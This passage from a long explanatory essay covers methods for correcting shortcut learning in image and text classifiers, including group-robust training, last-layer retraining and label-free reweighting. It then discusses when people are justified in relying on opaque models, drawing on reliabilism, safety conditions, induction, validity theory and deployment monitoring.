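The penalty alone lowered worst-group accuracy. A network that cannot fit everything has to make some errors, and ordinary training puts them in the smallest group because errors there raise the average loss least. Group-robust training prevents this. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the penalty. On MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty did not help, early stopping with group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%.

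On CelebA, a developer who chose by average accuracy would have picked the wrong network. Ordinary training with a strong penalty produced the highest average accuracy of the four networks but the lowest worst-group accuracy.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group-robust training changes the whole network and needs a group label for every training example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that it can be enough to retrain only the last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. The last layer of a classifier works like the logistic regression in the earlier worked example, and the layers before it, which compute the features, stay unchanged. Retraining the last layer this way matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks with a small fraction of the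 computation.

Retraining the last layer can help only if the earlier layers already compute something useful about the bird. To check whether they do, the researchers trained networks on Waterbirds pictures, varying the share in which the background matched the bird, then tested them on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Tested on land and water | Tested on grey |
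|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had never seen an exception did very badly when the background was misleading, but without a background it recognised birds almost as well as the others. It had learned the intended feature but gave the background too much weight.

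These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to another image, like those Shah and colleagues used. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still identify the second image well when it showed a digit or an item of clothing. It did much less well with cars and trucks, unless the first digit failed to match the label in at least 1% of the training pictures.

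This qualifies the theory of gradient starvation, which holds that a network learns little about other features once it is confident. A feature can have almost no influence on the network's answers and still be available in the layer below. But the experiment with cars and trucks suggests that starvation can be severe when one feature is much harder to learn than the other and there are no exceptions.

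Even when the intended feature is available, a new last layer may not remove the shortcut completely. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) used pictures of a digit (the shortcut) joined to a photographed object (the intended feature). They replaced either the digit or the object with one from another picture and measured how much the network's output changed. The object accounted for 69.9% of the total effect after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. In a network trained without misleading digits, it accounted for 95.6%.

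Chew and Wang traced the remaining influence to a step that averages each feature over the whole picture. A single feature can respond to the digit in one place and the object in another, and averaging mixes the two responses before the last layer. Replacing this step with one that learns which parts of the picture to use, and retraining it along with the last layer, raised the object's share to 95.2%.

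The groups for retraining can be formed without human annotators. Ravuru and Srivastava formed them from the patterns UNMASK had found, then retrained the last layer of a BERT model that detects abusive comments. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported with hand-labelled groups. But on the sentence pairs, retraining the last layer lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. A different method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test of word overlap, from about 52% to 65%. This method trains a simple model to predict the label from the cues alone, so that the main model learns mainly what the cues cannot explain.

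### Working without group labels

If nobody knows which examples are exceptions, the network's behaviour may help to find them. Large networks tend to memorise exceptions, and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) makes use of this. The idea is that a small change to the input can easily alter a memorised answer, but should not alter one based on a rule that covers thousands of pictures.

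Kumar trained a network on Waterbirds, blurred every training picture and recorded whether the network's answer changed. It changed for about 70% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class by whether the answer had changed and retrained the network from the same starting point, showing it all four groups equally often.

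| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.3% |
| Balanced by the blur test | 88.9% | 80.8% |
| Balanced by the true groups | 92.3% | 85.8% |

The method achieved about four-fifths of the gain that true group labels would have brought. Only 169 of the 462 pictures it flagged were real exceptions, but showing the network an ordinary picture too often does little harm.

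The result comes from one data set and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other blur strengths. Blurring also suits Waterbirds particularly well, because it leaves the broad colours of land and water intact. If the cue were a small tag, blurring might remove it, and the method could flag the ordinary pictures instead of the exceptions.

Other methods presented as working without group labels have used them indirectly. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. It needs no group labels for training, but its developers used some to choose the settings. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared it with many other methods under different assumptions about what a developer knows. The published worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds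 was 86.7%. Gourabathina and colleagues ran it without any group labels and got 71.2%, hardly better than the 69.1% from ordinary training. Some of the gap between the published result and theirs may come from their implementation.

Their own method, MARLA, did much better under the same conditions, scoring 90.1%. It takes held-out examples where the network gives the correct label a low probability, finds the features that vary most among them, and corrects the last layer only along those features.

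Gourabathina and colleagues prove that group-robust training does not protect a group that the developer leaves out, and can make results for that group worse than ordinary training would. Using a registry of heart patients, they chose settings based on accuracy by age group, then measured accuracy for the worst-performing group defined by both age and sex. Ordinary training scored 91.1%. Eight of the 15 alternative methods scored below 60%, and only two did better than ordinary training, by margins small enough to be due to chance.

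### Do the repairs hold up?

Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training on Waterbirds ranged from 57.3% to 73.8% in these papers, so gains from different papers are hard to compare. A fair comparison requires the same data, network and effort in choosing settings for every method.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made such a comparison for methods that learn from several sources of data and must work on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bed, DomainBed, with seven collections of data sets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best published methods on all seven collections. They also argue that an algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, because a developer has no labelled data from the new source to choose them with.

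DomainBed is good evidence that earlier gains were due in large part to uneven comparisons, but weaker evidence that shortcuts cannot be removed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that many such benchmarks do not make the cue unreliable enough to penalise a model for using it. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where examples that contradict the cue form their own groups, the gains from group-robust training are far too large for tuning alone to explain.

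Delzer and Bender tested the repairs under harder conditions. Apart from one small medical collection, their data sets each had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with eight and two images respectively in the smallest groups. They first trained networks in the ordinary way. One was trained to recognise cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, where the hospital predicted the diagnosis 98% of the time. It scored 99.0% on the validation images and 55.3% on test images with groups of equal size.

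They then applied several repairs, including Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. This method edits a picture until the network changes its answer, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the edit must have altered a cue, and the edited picture goes into the training set with its original label. The table gives the mean of the four groups' accuracies. "Strong" means that the cue predicted both classes 98% of the time, and "one-sided" means that it did so for only one class.

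| Task and cue | Before repair | Last layer | Group-robust | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (strong) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smile; watermark (strong) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Cancer; hospital (strong) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Cancer; hospital (one-sided) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

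Editing pictures usually worked best, but the expert in these experiments was another network, trained on data without the misleading correlation. A developer with such data would not need the repair, so in practice a person would have to do the judging. Last-layer retraining did worse than in the original study, partly because Delzer and Bender reused training pictures that the networks had memorised. It did better on the follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group instead of eight.

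Validation often made the repaired networks look much better than they were. With two examples in a group, the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%, and getting both right is compatible with an error rate as high as 78%. Developers who try hundreds of settings will find some that get both right by luck. For one repair, which erases the cue from the network's internal representation, the settings that scored best in validation gave 76.6% on the follicle test images, while an almost identical version would have given 81.1%. With another repair and group labels from clustered heat maps, choosing by validation score was no better than choosing at random.

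### Scale and varied data

A larger model trained on more varied data may still need these repairs. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS without any repair, above the 65% that BERT reached with the best repair. It also did not rely on three of the cues for contradiction that BERT used. But on the abusive comments, its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, lower than BERT's 59.0%. More pretraining weakened the reliance on overlapping words but not the association between mentions of certain groups and abuse, possibly because that association is also common in the text used for pretraining.

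The Waterbirds experiments suggest that the variety that matters is examples in which the shortcut conflicts with the label. When half of the backgrounds conflicted with the bird, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, about as good as the best repairs. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels had a similar effect. Adding pictures with the same proportion of conflicting backgrounds would not have broken the link between bird and background, but it would have increased the number of exceptions, which can help a network learn the harder feature.

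Large datasets naturally contain exceptions to many correlations, which probably explains much of the improvement in newer models. But they don't show developers which correlations remain. The vision-language models tested in SpuriVerse had been trained on enormous and varied data and still failed on many misleading cues, and further training against such cues reduced their accuracy on ordinary questions.

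### When there are no exceptions

Group-robust training needs training data that includes exceptions to the shortcut, along with labels that identify them. Last-layer retraining needs a small set of examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Kumar's method and MARLA don't need group labels, but they can only correct failures that occur in the data they use. UNMASK needs a cue that a language model can propose and express in code.

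*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. This was the case in the COVID-19 collections that had a separate source for infected patients. No reweighting of those X-rays could separate the disease from the source, because every X-ray fit a rule based on the disease and a rule based on the source equally well. A developer would have to collect X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals, or create the missing examples.

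Delzer and Bender cite earlier work in which edited pictures helped even when cue and label always agreed. Editing can create examples in which they disagree, but only for cues that the editing program can change and that the expert recognises as irrelevant. A radiologist can see that swapping the letters on an X-ray does not change the patient's condition, but may not be able to tell whether a faint change in texture is a sign of disease or a trace of the scanner.

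## When is it justified to rely on a model whose workings are unknown?

Nobody can follow the millions of calculations by which a deep network turns an X-ray into a diagnosis. People who rely on one anyway usually have some version of this argument in mind:

1. The model was right about nearly all the held-out cases.
2. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that is right most of the time.
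3. Someone who believes the model's next answer is therefore justified.

The first premise is often true, and many philosophers accept something like the second. But the argument is incomplete because it doesn't specify which cases the process has to be right about. The earlier model that used only a cue was right 99.5% of the time on familiar data and 50% of the time on other data, so whether it is reliable depends on which cases we consider.

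*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* argues that the range cannot be every possible input. An AI system is typically reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over the full set of possible inputs. A fracture detector would give worthless answers about holiday photographs, but this is no reason for a hospital to distrust it on wrists. The paper also argues that describing the process in more detail does not solve the problem. If so, something else has to determine the range.

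### Reliability without understanding

The second premise comes from reliabilism, a theory of justification that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. Goldman illustrates it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whether or not the drinker knows how the machine works. A good cup tomorrow is less likely if an unreliable machine made today's by luck.

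Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists are justified in believing a computer simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. They call this view computational reliabilism. A simulation may take so many steps that no human could check them all, even with full access to every one. If justification required such a check, scientists could hardly ever be justified in believing a simulation's results. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning, as an alternative to the view that justification requires showing how an algorithm produces its outputs.

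Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly computes the intended mathematical model, and validation checks that the results match the world well enough for an intended use.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
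- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence on its own in most cases.

In the engineering literature that Durán and Formanek draw on, validation has three parts: engineers measure a model's accuracy against observations, extend that estimate to the conditions of the intended use, and decide whether the accuracy is sufficient there. Held-out validation covers only the first part, so it provides less justification for relying on a model than its name suggests.

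Robustness analysis is also harder to apply to networks. Durán and Formanek give the example of two epidemic simulations for Italy, one that followed individuals and one that modelled movement between regions. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak and differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect. Their agreement is informative because their structures were so different. Networks trained on the same photographs may agree only because they share a shortcut, as models trained on celebrity photographs seem to do when they label blond men.

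Durán and Formanek also demand more than Goldman did. They require a scientist who thinks that a particular check is reliable to be able to give reasons for thinking so, though they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. By this standard, someone who cites a network's held-out score also needs a reason to think that such scores are a good guide to the cases at hand. Computational reliabilism therefore supports relying on a model that nobody understands, but the simple argument alone is not enough to justify doing so.

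Medicine provides the best precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. They have also adopted treatments for plausible reasons that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent it got more lung cancer, and died at a higher rate, than those who did not. A hospital that rejects the most accurate model because nobody can explain it may expose its patients to avoidable errors.

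This is a strong argument against requiring an explanation, but a weaker one for relying on held-out scores. Companies test a drug on patients with a named condition, and about half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, despite good earlier results. A held-out score is more like those earlier results. The equivalent of the last stage is a study like the Swedish mammography trial, which measured what happened to patients when radiologists used the AI.

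### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that even a reliable model may not deserve trust. Trusting a model here means treating its answer as sufficient grounds for belief. Vandenburgh thinks such trust requires the user to be in a position to know that the answer is correct, and that knowledge takes more than a justified belief that happens to be true.

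If someone glances at a clock that stopped at 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14, their belief about the time is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right, but they do not know the time. Statistical evidence can also fall short of knowledge. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, it is probably responsible for an accident involving an unidentified bus, but that figure alone would not justify punishing it. Similarly, a model that never diagnoses a disease found in 2% of patients is right 98% of the time, but its answers do not depend on the patient.

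According to a popular account, such cases lack safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. A model's answer is therefore safe if it would also be correct in every sufficiently similar situation where the model gives the same answer.

It is difficult to define d. Vandenburgh shows that counting differences between pixels does not work. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the pixels could have been very different even though the situation would have been almost the same. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the pixels would have been identical to those in the infected patient's X-ray, but much else about the world would have had to be different.

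Vandenburgh suggests instead that a possibility is close if it is probable enough given the model's answer. Suppose a detector mistakes SARS for COVID-19. If it flags one patient with SARS for every 500 with COVID-19 at one hospital, the chance that a flagged patient there has SARS is 0.2%. If it flags 100 with SARS for every 500 with COVID-19 at another, the chance is about 17%. On Vandenburgh's view, a doctor at the second hospital could not know from an alarm that a patient has COVID-19, even when the alarm is correct.

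Safety defined this way is close to reliability measured over the right cases, since a reliabilist would also object to a detector that is wrong about one alarm in six. The two views differ more clearly on a classifier that tells gulls from warblers by checking for water. Vandenburgh considers its answers unsafe even if it is very reliable in practice, because replacing the gull with a warbler would not change the answer. But if warblers never appear over the water in front of a particular camera, that replacement is improbable, and by Vandenburgh's own suggestion it should not count. Someone deciding whether to install the classifier there would also have no reason to care about it.

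The safety condition is still useful, because people seldom know which situations will never arise. It directs attention to particular changes they can test, such as a new bird against the old background. It is also less strict than a ban on irrelevant features. In Vandenburgh's example, a model must report whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant input y that is 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. Its answer is always right, even though it uses y.

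Vandenburgh's claim that action requires knowledge is harder to accept as a general rule. People take an umbrella at a 40% chance of rain, and screening programmes call back many women who turn out to be healthy. The claim is more convincing where nobody will recheck the answer, or where a person can reasonably object to being judged by an irrelevant feature.

### What shortcuts add to the problem of induction

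Anyone who argues from tested cases to untested ones assumes that the two are alike. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nothing can establish this, because logic does not guarantee it and we cannot appeal to past experience without already assuming that the future will resemble the past. The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical counterpart in machine learning. They state that every learning algorithm does badly in some possible situations where another would do well.

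Sterkenburg concludes that learning theory can justify a method only relative to assumptions, which the engineer expresses by choosing the set of rules the method can pick from. Whether that set contains a good rule depends on what the engineer already knows about the problem. Sterkenburg accepts this dependence because inquiry always starts from beliefs that nobody has a real reason to doubt, and there are better and worse ways to proceed from them. Sterkenburg acknowledges that this account fits deep learning only loosely, since engineers choose architectures largely by trial and error and do not understand the architectures' biases well.

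A held-out test avoids some of this relativity because it directly measures the chosen rule's error, whatever set the rule came from. Relying on the result still means assuming that new cases will come from the same distribution as the test cases, so it matters whether anyone has a real reason to doubt that.

Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Charles Peirce's observation that writing down a question about an assumption doesn't by itself create the kind of doubt that should start an inquiry. For most practical purposes, Hume's problem of induction is only a written question of this kind. It applies equally to bread, bridges and neural networks, and no test could settle it. Shortcuts give people more specific reasons for doubt. Someone who doubts that a skin-cancer detector will work at a new clinic can identify ink as the misleading cue, cite an experiment in which ink caused false alarms,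 and predict more false alarms wherever doctors mark more moles. A test at the clinic could show that this doubt is unfounded.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, points out that the features a network uses often match no human concept, which makes shortcuts difficult to anticipate. In such cases, scientists cannot establish that the network's outputs meet the standards of their field. The suspicion that a network has some unknown shortcut is vaguer than the suspicion about ink, but there is evidence for it, since researchers have found shortcuts in many networks with excellent test scores. They mostly looked where they expected trouble, so nobody can say how often a newly validated model has a serious shortcut.

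### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long debated whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for accommodating it. A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and otherwise predicts it. General relativity predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and observations later confirmed this. The confirmation would have counted for less if Einstein had adjusted the theory to give that result.

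Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that most of a model's correct outputs are closer to accommodation than to prediction, although engineers call every output a prediction. In their view, training selects a model to fit patterns rather than individual examples. A held-out image from the same source contains the same patterns as the training images, so a correct answer about it is an accommodation even though the model never saw that image. An image from another source contains both familiar and new patterns, so a correct answer about it falls between accommodation and prediction.

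To illustrate this, the researchers trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, to recognise metastases (cancer that has spread from elsewhere) in patches of lymph-node tissue. The patches came from two Dutch hospitals that prepare and stain their slides differently, with ten slides from each. They trained it on up to 32,000 patches from eight of the first hospital's slides, repeating the training with five random seeds. The AUC averaged 0.98 on the first hospital's other two slides and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from the second hospital.

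The network ranked a patch without a metastasis above one with a metastasis in about 6% of pairs at the second hospital, compared with 2% at the first. The increase may be larger or smaller than threefold, since the first hospital's AUC of 0.98 varied by about 0.02 between seeds. Ten slides per hospital is also a small sample, however many patches they contain.

These AUCs show that the network transferred fairly well between two hospitals, a result that would fit whether we call its answers predictions or accommodations. The researchers had randomly varied the brightness and colour of the training patches, which probably helped by making the stain a less useful cue. Some of the models that Miller and colleagues tested on the same collection, Camelyon17, did much worse at a new hospital.

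Pizzochero and Ratti infer that accommodation dominates from a further measurement, which compares new patches with the training patches. Before giving its answer, the network represents each patch as a list of 512 numbers. Pizzochero and Ratti scale each list to the same length, calculate the average distance from a new patch to its k nearest training patches, and divide by √2 to get a "prediction score" from 0 (identical to a training patch) to 1 (nothing in common with any of them). With k = 10, the median score for correct answers at the second hospital was 0.11, and the highest was 0.36.

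This inference is weak because the distances depend on what the network represents. A network that relied only on the stain would place a new patch with a familiar stain among its training patches, however unusual the tissue was. The score also barely separates the two hospitals. Depending on k, the median score for correct answers ran from 0.10 to 0.18 at the training hospital and from 0.10 to 0.19 at the other. On Pizzochero and Ratti's account, however, correct answers are pure accommodations at the training hospital but not at the other.

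The same problem affects their check on ESM-2, a larger model that fills in missing parts of proteins. They tested it on 300 proteins that were added to a database about five years after the model's training data ended, and the median score for its correct answers was 0.17. This result is believable because many new entries are relatives of old ones, but it also depends on the model's own measure of similarity.

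Pizzochero and Ratti consider the objection that, by their standard, general relativity would also be an accommodation, since gravity had already shaped the data that Einstein knew. They reply that Einstein also used principles from outside those data to choose his theory, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, whereas the constraints on a network are generic. This seems right, and it explains why a physicist can be more confident about an untested case than the user of a network can. The physicist has independent reasons to think the same law applies there.

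Their conclusion about evidence does not depend on the score, and it is more useful to anyone relying on a model. Correct answers at the second hospital are evidence that the network uses features of metastases. Its success on held-out slides from the first hospital shows that it did not merely memorise its training slides, but a network that relied on how that hospital prepares slides would have done just as well.

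### Which claim does the score support?

Freiesleben and Zezulka evaluate specific conclusions about a model rather than its reliability in general. They borrow a procedure from validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide what they can justifiably conclude about a person from a test score. The researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The table applies four of their kinds of inference to a model that finds fractures in wrist X-rays.

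| Inference | What has to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The test cases are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous | 95% right on held-out X-rays from hospital A, so about 95% right on others like them |
| Extrapolation | Performance stays similar on related data and informative across other measures | About as accurate at hospital B |
| Conceptualisation | The data and the measure represent the real task | Good at finding fractures, not only at matching the labels in the records |
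| Decision | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups and has no harmful wider effects | Patients without an alarm can go home |

A held-out score supports only the first row. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, since one failed span can invalidate the conclusion. For example, the ImageNet challenge counted a model as correct if any of its five guesses was the right label. A model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would have got full marks, so this score is a doubtful measure of how well the model recognises what is in a picture.

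A decision based on a model's predictions can also be wrong when every prediction is accurate. A network trained to predict which patients would die of pneumonia rated those with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care, some of these patients could have been denied it and died.

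The costs of errors determine how accurate a model has to be. Suppose that acting on a correct alarm brings a benefit B, acting on a false one does harm H, and a share p of the alarms are correct. Acting on the alarms does more good than harm on average if pB > (1 − p)H, which means that

p > H / (B + H)

If an alarm only prompts a quick examination, H might be a tenth of B, and p would have to exceed 9%. If it triggers a risky treatment, H might equal B, and p would have to exceed 50%. In Wong and colleagues' study, between 13% and 26% of the alarms from the second version of Epic's sepsis model were correct. With these invented values of H and B, a hospital would be justified in relying on the model to decide whom to examine but not whom to treat. The hospital has to estimate p from its own patients. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* adds that when an error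 could have serious moral or legal consequences, the people responsible may not simply assume that a system's results are correct.

### People use shortcuts too

Doctors often cannot say exactly what led them to a diagnosis, and some of the cues they use may be irrelevant. Vandenburgh also notes that a determined deceiver can fool anyone, for instance by disguising a mule as a zebra. If we could rely only on judgments that are robust to every possible change, we couldn't rely on radiologists either. The comparison is a good reason to reject such a strict standard, but it doesn't show that a network's shortcuts are no worse than a person's.

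People know from long experience where human judgement fails, such as in poor light or at the end of a long shift, and can allow for it. Networks fail in less familiar ways. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, an image of a cat with elephant skin rarely misled people but usually misled the networks. A network's mistakes also repeat at every site that uses it. A second opinion catches many errors when doctors at different clinics have different bad habits, but if the clinics all use the same network and it reacts to ink in an image, running it again will repeat the error.

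Networks are easier to rely on than doctors in one respect, because researchers can measure a network's shortcuts much more precisely than a doctor's. They can run a network on ten thousand old cases, change a single cue and run it again, whereas no radiologist would agree to read that many cases twice. Whether a hospital should prefer the network depends on how both perform on the same kind of patients in the same conditions. If the network makes fewer and less harmful errors there, its use of shortcuts is not a reason to prefer the doctor.

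### Closing the gap

The simple argument needs to name the cases it is about, and it needs some further premises:

1. The model has a bounded use, with a stated kind of input, a stated setting and a stated decision.
2. On a random sample from that use, it was right often enough for that decision, given the costs of errors. This also holds for any subgroups and exceptions that someone has reason to worry about.
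3. If the cases change, someone will notice before the errors do too much harm.
4. The system passes a case to a person if it is too unlike those in the sample.
5. People are therefore justified in relying on the model for that decision.

None of this requires knowing how the model works. A sample from actual use includes the effects of any shortcuts, as often as they occur there. The conclusion could still be false, because Hume's doubt about induction remains, but the evidence addresses the specific doubts anyone has raised.

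Detecting a drop in a deployed model's accuracy requires continual checking. Suppose a hospital's model was right 95% of the time at first, and the hospital checks a random sample of 400 of its answers. If the hospital raises an alarm when fewer than 370 are correct, it will detect a fall to 90% about 94% of the time, and will raise a false alarm about 1% of the time when accuracy has not changed. Checking ten answers a day, the hospital will need 40 days to complete the sample. In that time, a model that has fallen to 90% and handles 100 patients a day will make about 200 extra errors. A collapse to 50% would be obvious within two days. The hospital also has to check patients whom the model classified as healthy, or it will not find the cases the model missed.

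Pizzochero and Ratti's experiment gives some idea of how much abstention can help. At the second hospital, the network's wrong answers had a median prediction score of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the correct ones, and it was also less confident about patches far from its training data. If it answered only when the score was at most 0.21, it would keep nine-tenths of its correct answers and avoid somewhat less than half of its errors. For a network that had classified 900 of 1,000 patches correctly, this would raise accuracy on the patches it still answered from 90% to at most 94% and leave up to 140 patches for a pathologist to examine.

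Abstention works best on inputs that differ from the training data. It offers little protection against a shortcut whose cue is present, because the input then resembles the training data and the model can be wrong with high confidence. Finding these errors requires testing the model on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Models with no fixed range of inputs

A fracture detector has one task, so a hospital can draw a random sample of the cases it will face. A general-purpose language model may draft contracts and answer medical questions, and its users will later ask for things that nobody has tried. Nobody can list these requests in advance, so nobody can sample them at random. If the developer has not published the training data, users also cannot tell which requests are unlike anything in it.

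Researchers therefore try to measure broad abilities, such as legal reasoning, that would matter for many tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka think such tests can be useful, but only if there is a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and the test represents the behaviour that the theory connects with it. Otherwise, a test can leave out part of the ability or reward something else. The CLADDER questions about cause and effect seem to have rewarded something else, since a simple classifier could answer most of them from superficial features. Psychologists have found these conditions hard to meet even for people, after decades of work, and it is unclear whether a theory of human abilities would apply to language models. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now use benchmarks to make claims about general abilities, since DARPA adopted benchmarks to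 get away from such claims.

An organisation can avoid much of this by limiting what it uses the model for. If an insurer uses a language model only to sort incoming letters into twelve categories, it can measure the model's accuracy on several hundred randomly chosen letters. It doesn't need to know how well the model writes poetry or reasons about law. The insurer has to repeat the test when the provider updates the model, since two models with the same score can behave differently.

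Relying on a model whose workings are unknown can also be justified if each answer is checked. A mathematician who accepts a proof that a language model wrote in Lean is relying on the Lean checker, not on the model. Even if the model fails 99 times out of 100, the proof that passes is just as well supported, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Few other tasks have answers that are so much easier to check than to produce. For example, someone has to read a long document to be sure that a summary of it leaves out nothing important.
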